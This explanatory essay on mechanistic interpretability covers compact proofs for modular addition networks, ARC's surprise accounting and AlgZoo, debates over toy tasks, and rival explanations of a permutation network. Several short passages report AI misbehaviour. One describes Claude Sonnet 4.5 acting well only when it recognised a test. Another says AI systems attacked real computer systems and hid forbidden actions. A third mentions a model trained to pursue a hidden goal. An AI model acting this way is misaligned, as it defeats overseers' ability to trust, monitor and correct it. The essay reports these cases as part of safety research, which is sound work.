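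The weights support this account. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase. A straight line explained over 99% of the variance at one key frequency. The phases covered the whole circle, though they were unevenly spaced. Across all inputs, the neurons' sum approximated the exact integral with an average error of 3–5%.

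Yip and colleagues then bounded the error without running the layer on every input. The slope of the curve they needed to bound never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons, and the result holds for all a, b and c. The bounds came to 48–70% of the integral's typical size. Any bound below 100% gives some information, but these are more than ten times the real errors. They don't account for overestimates in some places partly cancelling underestimates in others, and Yip and colleagues didn't find an efficient way to include this. The bounds also apply to the layer's output, not to the network's accuracy.

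Of the 151 trained networks, 100 had neurons whose input and output frequencies all matched. Within those 100, the approximation errors were below 10% for 82% of the combinations of network and key frequency, and the median bound for these combinations was 40%. The account therefore holds often but not always, even among networks with the same design and training.

When a and b are on opposite sides of a circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so the Pizza algorithm's logits should shrink. However, Yip and colleagues found that the logits fitted the Pizza formula less well (86% of the variance) than the formula without this weakness (98%). The hidden layer explains the difference. Most neurons also contain a smaller wave at twice their main frequency, and its contribution in the right direction is greatest exactly where the main wave's vanishes, which compensates for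 the weakness. An analysis that kept only each neuron's main frequency would have missed this effect.

The integral also helps explain why many imprecise neurons can add correctly. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with random phases give the right remainder with probability approaching 1 as their number grows, if each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two input phases. Swaroop proved a similar result for networks built from perfect cosine or square waves. These theorems concern idealised networks of unlimited width, so they don't guarantee that a particular trained network with 512 neurons will add correctly. Yip and colleagues' bound applies to actual weights, but it is much looser and fills the gap only for a close relative of Nanda and colleagues' network, whose attention varied with the input.

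### Estimates instead of proofs

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, even if most interactions are incidental. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that proving that something has no structure is hard throughout mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random makes that the obvious guess.

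ARC wants to allow guesses of this kind, in which researchers assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and then revise their estimate. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried this on a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. He summarised the spread of each internal quantity by ten typical values, passed these through the network's calculations, and treated several quantities as independent. He estimated the network's average probability of giving the right answer at 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. For versions of the network with random noise added to the weights, his estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, a kind of error that a valid proof rules out.

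ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network whose average output should be 0 according to a rough analysis, but which outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would count the output as 1 on those 100 inputs but keep the estimate at 0 for all the others until there was a structural reason to change it. Mechanistic estimates are therefore hard to get right, because researchers can't generalise from the network's observed behaviour without explaining it.

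The practical test compares a mechanistic estimate with sampling that uses the same amount of compute. If a network is 95.3% accurate, estimating its accuracy from 1,000 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much compute as those 1,000 runs must be at least as accurate. Because a single estimate could be accurate by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to its weights or retraining it from other random seeds. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match sampling if it receives suitable information about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

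ARC's test for full understanding is stricter. Surprise accounting measures how much of a result still looks like a coincidence, in bits. A fair coin landing heads is worth one bit, and ten heads in a row are worth ten. The total has two parts:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first part is a penalty for each fact in the explanation that holds only by coincidence, and the second is whatever remains unexplained. Without the penalty, a list of all the network's answers would count as an explanation.

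ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noting this takes 1 bit and reduces the total, including that bit, to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits, including the bit for the last gate, and leaves no surprise.

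Whether 23 bits is low enough depends on how much optimization went into choosing the network. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used. Wu suspected that his estimate for the maximum network, though accurate, would fail this test. An explanation can therefore predict a network's accuracy almost perfectly and still leave too many coincidences unexplained.

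### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo to show how difficult its standard is to meet, even for tiny networks. The collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on four families of algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each. With $h_t$ for the neurons' values after t numbers and $x_t$ for the next number, the rule is

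$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t)$$

The neurons start at zero. After the last number, the matrix $W^{oh}$ turns their values into one logit per position.

The smallest of the networks that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

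It handles the inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) as follows:

| Step | Input (3, 5) | Input (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons after the first number | (3, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Contribution of those neurons to the next step | (−3, 3) | (−5, 5) |
| Contribution of the second number | (5, −5) | (3, −3) |
| Sum before ReLU | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| Neurons after ReLU | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Logits | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
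| Answer | first position | second position |

In both cases, the answer is the position of the 3. The network works for any two different numbers, including negative ones, because the sum before ReLU is always the second number minus the first, followed by the first minus the second.

The trained version has 10 parameters and makes about one mistake in 13,000 on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and ARC worked out why. The difference between the two logits is a weighted difference of the inputs, $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive weights $a_0$ and $a_1$ change across six regions of the input plane. In four regions, knowing which weight is larger is enough to tell whether the network is right. In the other two, the network is always right only if the weights are equal, and in the trained network they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore misclassifies a thin wedge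 of inputs along the line $x_0=x_1$, about 1 in 13,000 of the total. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Of these, 14 come from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing the weights in four regions, and 22 from finding that the weights in the other two are nearly equal. ARC considers this a full understanding because training plausibly needed about that much selection to make those weights nearly equal. This comparison is weak because ARC estimated the amount of selection by argument and did not measure it.

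ARC admits that its analysis was close to brute force. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the same approach would soon need more bits than the weights contain. The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases for this network, and its estimate roughly matches sampling. It thinks that it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less confident of this than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate.

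The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles in this network and found five. One approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with the maximum of the numbers so far, though two of them leave one particular earlier number out of that maximum.

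Leaving out a number can help identify the second-largest. After the network reads 4, 7, 5, one neuron holds about 2, because 5 is 2 below the maximum. Another leaves out the 7 and holds about 0, because 5 is the largest remaining number. Together, these values indicate that 5 is the second-largest number so far. ARC used this idea for every position to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate.

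But the hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. ARC did not match 11 of the trained neurons to parts of the hand-built design, and most of those 11 are densely connected. The errors in ARC's approximations also grow as the neurons' roles become more complicated. ARC had a plausible account of part of the network but no good estimate of its accuracy. It set a public challenge to find a mechanistic method for this network that does as well as sampling for the same amount of computing.

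Two readers soon studied the network. One described the activity of four neurons with a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% on some subsets of the inputs. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

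The other reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as comparators and "wave neurons". According to this analysis, the neurons' combined state moves along a spiral as the network reads, and its angle encodes a position. A smaller correction indicates whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. Keane also found that setting all but the two largest inputs to zero raised accuracy to 100%, so the mistakes must come from interference by the other eight numbers.

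In much of interpretability, these findings would count as a good explanation. They fell short of ARC's standard because neither reader used them to estimate the network's accuracy. Keane was then asked to do so, and to deduce the relevant correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which reduces the network to a series of matrix multiplications, but a different series for every pair of positions. This still does not show how often the other eight numbers cause a wrong answer.

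No one appears to have solved the challenge since. When ARC launched a contest for estimation methods in June 2026, it still described the problem for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest is about random networks, where there has been more progress. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of untrained networks by calculating how means, correlations and higher-order statistics change from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

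Depth remains a problem even in untrained networks. In August 2026, the contestant jamesrahenry reported in *predicting a network without running* that well-designed sampling still beat pure formulas on the contest's 32-layer networks. Training adds another difficulty. The formulas work because activity in a wide random network is close to a bell curve, with small deviations that follow a known order of importance. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order deviations important, and an estimator would have to include the right ones.

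### Whether this is what understanding means

A natural reply is that ARC's standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of understanding. A mechanic can understand an engine without being able to calculate from its blueprints how often it will fail to start. People are generally said to understand a machine if they can identify its parts, describe what each one does, and predict what will happen if one is removed. Nanda and colleagues could do all of this for most of their network.

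ARC's standard also omits the usual expectation that a person does the understanding. ARC expects explanations of large networks to be as large as the networks and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, with an algorithm using them to make the estimates. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Even for the 10-parameter network, ARC's clearest success, the low surprise comes more from a handful of case checks than from an insight that carries over to larger networks. *Evaluating Explanations* takes the broader view that several virtues of an explanation matter and that compact proofs measure some of them, particularly accuracy and simplicity.

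One argument for the stricter standard is that a plausible story is much less likely to satisfy it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction to the idea, credits it with giving the field a clear goal in place of phrases such as "complete reverse-engineering". The 432-parameter network shows how the standards differ. Researchers can describe several of its parts and build a better network from the same idea, but they can't derive the original's 4.7% error rate.

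Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) argues that the demand for a fuller explanation is normal in other fields. When a calculation in mathematics or physics has a surprising result, people have almost always managed to explain it well enough that their deductions approximately match the result. Christiano, ARC's executive director, thinks it very likely that neural networks also have explanations of this kind, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network.

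The choice of standard makes little practical difference for a network that adds modulo 113, since anyone can check every pair. It matters for rare failures in networks with too many inputs to test. If a failure occurs once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it, and a description of what most neurons do won't reveal how likely it is. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues found that their methods outperformed sampling most on rare events, though so far only in untrained networks. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which include explaining trained networks automatically, before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

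## The view that small exact tasks say little about large models

Other researchers doubt that even a complete explanation of a small network would reveal much about large models. They argue that researchers know the right mathematics for an exact task in advance, that a small network carries out one procedure while a large model carries out many at once, and that the analysis depends on slow manual work by experts. If they are right, working out how a network adds modulo 113 is weak evidence that the same methods would succeed where nobody knows the answer.

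Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made this case in 2023 in a series of essays that judged interpretability by its usefulness to engineers. He objected that "toy" tasks have trivial solutions, which give researchers an "unrealistic advantage" in finding a mechanism. Engineers train neural networks because they can't write down a solution. Casper argued that if people can easily guess how a problem should be solved, it isn't a problem for deep learning. He therefore expected serious failures in advanced AI systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess.

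Casper also questioned how researchers choose tasks. The papers he reviewed didn't explain why they studied the tasks they did. If researchers try several tasks and publish only the one that gives a clean result, the method looks more reliable than it is. Casper compared this to p-hacking, in which scientists run many analyses and report only the one that gives a significant result. He raised this as a possibility and gave no evidence that anyone had done it.

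He thought the analysis of modular addition was thorough enough to leave "little room for plausible doubt" about how the network worked. He also wanted exploratory work on toy problems to continue, but not to take up most of the field's effort.

Neel Nanda came close to this position when he later reviewed his own work on modular addition. He was proud of the work but thought that people often overrated it, specifically the Fourier multiplication algorithm and the explanation of grokking. He thought its main contribution was to prove that researchers can reverse-engineer a trained network and find an algorithm they didn't expect. He said that he had picked, partly by accident, a problem that made this unusually easy, with a small model and a clean task.

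### How two research groups changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers instead choose a problem that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), find a task on current models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda, who led the paper on modular addition, and Bilal Chughtai, who led the paper on group composition, both signed the statement.

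The team gave several reasons. Models had become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, had been disappointing. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act over many steps.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a few interpretable parts. It had judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced that activity, but later decided this was a mistake because nobody knew how much error was acceptable. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from these parts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

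The statement's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. By comparing the model's internal activity on just two prompts, Anthropic's researchers obtained a pattern associated with evaluation. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction might have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though the DeepMind team thought this unlikely. The example is good evidence that a partial understanding can be useful, but it has little bearing on whether a complete one is possible.

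*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends exploring settings that resemble important aspects of future AI systems. It does not include toy models, tiny language models or models deliberately trained to misbehave among these settings, warning that with such models it is too easy to study "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects on toy models can be great but says they need a stronger justification.

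Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing how models think at other levels of abstraction.

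One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes inspecting internal activity directly more urgent. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These reasons concern what safety work needs now, so they are not evidence that the older programme was impossible or that small networks are misleading.

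### Doubts about full understanding

Doubting that small tasks are informative is different from doubting that anyone can completely reverse-engineer a large model. The DeepMind team's reasons for the second doubt come mostly from large models. One is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Another is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one part. It is a particular problem for the methods used on modular addition, because an important component can look unimportant when researchers ablate it. These obstacles would remain even if small networks were an excellent place to develop methods.

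Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) goes further, arguing that years of work on mechanisms have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field started from a flawed assumption. That criticism would apply equally to work on mechanisms that doesn't involve toy tasks.

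A researcher can be sceptical of toy tasks and still be optimistic about interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the search for deep causal theories of neural networks, but urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of only toy problems. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata says the outlook for understanding large networks is much better than he had feared, and recommends studying their neurons directly. ARC, by contrast, works on tiny networks but doubts that people will be able to read the explanations of large ones.

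### The case for starting small

ARC released AlgZoo partly in response to this debate. ARC thinks that researchers with ambitious goals have spent too much effort on partially understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It also thinks that understanding a model with a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand one with billions. Language models can easily perform the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to include how it performs them.

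This is a reasonable argument that small models are a necessary step, but it doesn't address Casper's objection that success on them is not enough. A language model might also find the second-largest number in a completely different way from ARC's recurrent networks. Researchers would then benefit from what they had learned about explaining networks, but they couldn't reuse their explanation of the recurrent networks. The argument also gives the DeepMind team no reason to change its plans, since the team no longer seeks full understanding.

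*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, appeared four days after the DeepMind statement. It argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. The author compares this to finding a bug with a debugger instead of adding print statements and guessing. The author also argues that understanding why a safety method works should make it easier to tell whether it will work on future models, which may be very different from current ones.

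The author also thinks that progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model picks the right name to complete a certain kind of sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLP layers. The author's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, by training models with sparse connections. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

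Under this plan, researchers would build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, an early language model, use what they learned to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. The plan is a better argument for studying small models than for studying exact tasks. GPT-1 is small by current standards, but it was trained on ordinary text, so researchers would face the problem of unknown rules from the start. One reader of the post proposed an even more gradual route, fully understanding one-layer toy models before moving to two layers and then four.

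The author admits that every existing interpretability technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. In the modular addition network, by contrast, replacing the logits with Nanda and colleagues' formula reduced the loss. This gap supports the sceptics' view that success on a small exact task does not automatically carry over to large models.

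Another reader objected that full human understanding is unattainable because AI systems absorb more detail about the world than one person can hold. Looking up only the details needed for one question wouldn't be enough, because a perfect answer would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. The reader asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if its goal is only to give more reliable answers. A third reader replied that ambitious work could be useful for longer. If developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they may train it to hide the signal, while a deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

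A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that scientists can rarely predict how an important breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by predicting its uses. The DeepMind team had already conceded that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but it expects too many to do so anyway because they enjoy that work most. The dispute is about how to divide effort, and the DeepMind team describes complete reverse-engineering as "one bet among several". Barez and colleagues likewise list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations.

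### Evidence that would test the premises

All three premises are empirical, though researchers have tested them unevenly.

The claim that exact tasks supply the right mathematics is true of modular addition and group composition, for which mathematicians had developed Fourier analysis and representation theory long before anyone looked for them in a neural network. But it is not true of all exact tasks, because knowing a task's rule does not always reveal how a network will carry it out. The rule for finding the second-largest number is just as exact, yet ARC still lacks a full explanation of its 432-parameter network. This exception does little to support the case for small tasks, since the clearest successes come from tasks for which the mathematics already existed.

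A fairer test would hide the answer from the researchers. Casper proposed such a challenge, in which researchers had to examine a small image classifier and a one-layer transformer and recover the program that generated their labels. He acknowledged that these were still toy problems, but the researchers would not have chosen them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a blind test in which one group trained a language model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the researchers also had access to data that included some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The test showed that researchers can find a goal they weren't told about, but it did not require them to explain how the model pursued it.

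The second premise, that large models run many procedures at once, is hard to deny, but it is unclear whether those procedures are too entangled to study separately. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

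testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises related results from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. In language models that send each input through only some of their neurons, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by just 2.9%. testingthewaters found the work convincing but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. If the results hold up, large models are less tangled than many researchers feared. Even so, knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing the algorithm. In the modular addition network, researchers could label most neurons by frequency before they could explain how the ReLU layer combined them.

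The claim about manual work is the most likely to become outdated. Casper thought the hard part of reverse-engineering was forming a good hypothesis about the mechanism, and that toy tasks let people avoid this problem by guessing. He wanted the field to prioritise automating that step above all other work on mechanisms. A reader replied that full automation was too strict a requirement, and that it would be enough if human labour stayed constant as networks grew, or increased only with the logarithm of their size. By 2025, the DeepMind team counted AI agents' ability to carry out some investigations among the field's successes. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to measure how much human time it takes to meet a fixed standard of explanation on increasingly large networks.

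Even if all three premises are true, they show only that success on small tasks is weak evidence about large models. The methods might still work there. The best evidence against the sceptical view would be a mechanism or method that researchers first worked out on an exact task and then used to make correct, unexpected predictions about a large model. Arithmetic in language models is a natural place to look for such evidence, because the answers are exact but the model has also learned much else.

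## Can one network have two explanations?

Two teams reverse-engineered the same kind of permutation network and reached different conclusions. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns each permutation into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no matrix multiplication, except in one very simple case. They concluded that the network determines which of many overlapping sets contain the answer.

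The network has no attention. It looks up the two permutations in separate tables, because their order matters, and passes the results to a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on the first permutation, a, to a number that depends only on the second, b, and then applies the ReLU. Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe a neuron completely: its response to each a, its response to each b, and its effect on the logit of each answer c. The teams disagreed about the pattern in these lists and about how the neurons work together.

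### Matrices that stand for permutations

A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to every element a of a group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. For permutations, the obvious choice is a matrix that shuffles the entries of a vector. With three objects, this matrix swaps the last two:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}7\\8\\9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}7\\9\\8\end{pmatrix}$$

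These 3 × 3 matrices contain a redundant part. Shuffling the entries of the vector (1, 1, 1) never changes it, so that direction carries no information about the permutation. The vectors whose entries add up to zero form a plane. On this plane, the six permutations act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which 2 × 2 matrices can describe. No line through the origin in this plane maps to itself under all six, so this representation is irreducible.

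The same step reduces the 5 × 5 matrices for $S_5$ to 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to everything, and the sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives a second representation with 4 × 4 matrices. Two more have 5 × 5 matrices, and the last has 6 × 6 matrices.

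The character of an element $a$, written $\chi(a)$, is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries. The 5 × 5 matrix of a permutation has a 1 on its diagonal for each object that stays in place, so its trace counts those objects. Dropping the redundant direction subtracts 1, so in the standard representation the identity has character 4 and a single swap has character 2.

### Multiplying the matrices

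In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the embedding looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, and the hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$. The output weights then give each candidate c the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)=\chi(abc^{-1})$$

If c is the right answer, $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, where the character takes its largest value. The multiplication is the only difficult step, as in Nanda and colleagues' network.

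Modular addition is a special case. For a key frequency k, the representation of a number x is a rotation by the angle $w_kx$:

$$\rho(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos w_kx&-\sin w_kx\\ \sin w_kx&\cos w_kx\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying two of these matrices produces the angle-addition identities that Nanda and colleagues found. A rotation by θ has trace 2 cos θ, so the score for c is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is their formula apart from the factor of 2.

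For $S_5$, the score in the standard representation also has a simple meaning. It is the number of objects that c sends to the same place as the correct answer, minus 1. The table adds the sign representation with equal weight:

| How c differs from the correct answer | Number of such candidates | Standard | Sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| One swap | 10 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
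| A cycle of three objects | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two separate swaps | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A cycle of four | 30 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A cycle of five | 24 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A cycle of three and a swap | 20 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The standard representation is enough to pick out the right answer, but the sign representation widens the margin from 2 to 3 by lowering the scores of the closest wrong answers. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) proved in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* that a network using only the sign, which tells it whether each input is even or odd, can answer at most one pair in 60 correctly.

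The logits of Chughtai and colleagues' main network had a correlation of 0.767 with the standard characters, 0.509 with the sign characters, and none with the characters of the other representations. Because the two sets of characters are uncorrelated, the squares of these figures add up to the 84.8% of variance explained. The weights also fit the algorithm. Each embedding used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix and one for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 responded only to the standard representation, seven responded only to the sign, and two never became active. Chughtai and colleagues could also read the matrix $\rho(ab)$ off the hidden layer almost without error.

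They could explain the multiplication itself only for the sign. If s and t are the signs of a and b, each equal to 1 or −1, four neurons are enough:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=2st$$

They expected the 4 × 4 matrices to work similarly but did not determine how. Only 11.3% of the variance in the 119 standard neurons matched $\rho(ab)$. Another 76.7% matched $\rho(a)$ or $\rho(b)$ separately, and the remaining 12% matched none of the three. Keeping only the 11.3% left the loss unchanged, so only the product mattered, but this did not show how the neurons computed it.

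Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks on $S_5$ from different random seeds. Most networks used two representations, typically the sign and the four-dimensional standard representation, but some used more. The other four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The preference for the standard representation was puzzling because the other four-dimensional one, which is the product of the standard and the sign, gives better performance for the same total weight.

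### Sorting permutations into cosets

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. The even permutations in $S_5$ are an example, since performing two of them in a row always gives an even permutation. The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form another subgroup, $H_1$.

If we apply each member of $H_1$ and then one fixed permutation, we get a coset of $H_1$, whose 24 members all send object 1 to the same place. There are five such cosets, one for each place. If we apply the fixed permutation first, we get a different kind of coset, whose members all send the same object to place 1.

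Stander and colleagues noticed that a typical neuron's responses took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. To test this, they compared the variation inside the cosets with the neuron's total variation, for all 156 subgroups of $S_5$. In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, over 99.2% of neurons varied less inside the cosets of some subgroup than overall. For the vast majority, the variation inside the cosets was less than a millionth of the total.

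The simplest case is a neuron that responds to the sign of a and to minus the sign of b:

| a | b | Sum before ReLU | After ReLU | Product ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | Odd |

The product is always odd when this neuron is active, but it could be odd or even when the neuron is inactive, because ReLU turns the −2 in the last row into 0. A second neuron with both responses reversed is active only in that row.

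This works because knowing the parity of a and b is enough to know the parity of ab. Most subgroups don't have this property, so the network uses them in pairs. Stander and colleagues' main example is a neuron based on $H_1$ and $H_5$, the permutations that leave object 5 in place. Suppose that a acts first and sends object 1 to place j, and that b then moves whatever is in place i to place 5. The neuron's response to a is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as j goes from 1 to 5. Its response to b is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as i goes from 1 to 5. These are the sums before ReLU:

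| | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 | i = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **j = 1** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **j = 2** | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **j = 3** | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **j = 4** | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| **j = 5** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is 0 exactly when i equals j, which means that a sends object 1 to the place from which b sends it to place 5. The product ab then sends 1 to 5, and it does so in no other case. As with the sign, ReLU erases the negative half of the table, and a neuron with reversed responses restores it. If either neuron is active, ab does not send 1 to 5, and the output weights lower the logits of every answer that sends 1 to 5.

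There are 25 ways to pair an object with a place, and each pair defines the set of permutations that send that object to that place. The correct answer belongs to five of these sets, which together identify it. The neurons for those five sets stay inactive, so nothing lowers the correct answer's logit. Any wrong answer sends at least two objects to the wrong place, so active neurons lower its logit.

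Stander and colleagues tested this account by removing neurons. In 126 of the 128 networks trained on $S_5$, removing every neuron that did not fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged. In the other two, accuracy fell to 98% and 99%. They also made changes whose effects they could predict. For instance, reversing the sign of a neuron's responses to both a and b should do no harm, because a sum of 0 stays 0. Reversing only one should severely harm performance, because the responses would no longer cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then keep both halves of the table. All of these predictions were correct.

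They also objected directly to the earlier account. Apart from the sign representation, they found no evidence of representation matrices in the embeddings or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer. $S_5$ has far more subgroups than irreducible representations, so the two descriptions can't match one to one. Neurons based on the same subgroup sometimes used different representations in different networks but behaved identically. The output weights also supported the coset explanation, with an average correlation of 0.81 between neurons for the same coset and almost no correlation between neurons that only used related subgroups, even though these often shared a representation.

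One fact counted against Stander and colleagues' own account. A pattern that is constant on cosets will usually mix several representations, but the neurons' patterns almost always involved only one. The researchers could not explain this. Chughtai and colleagues had seen the embeddings of their main network cluster into cosets, but they couldn't tell whether this was meaningful.

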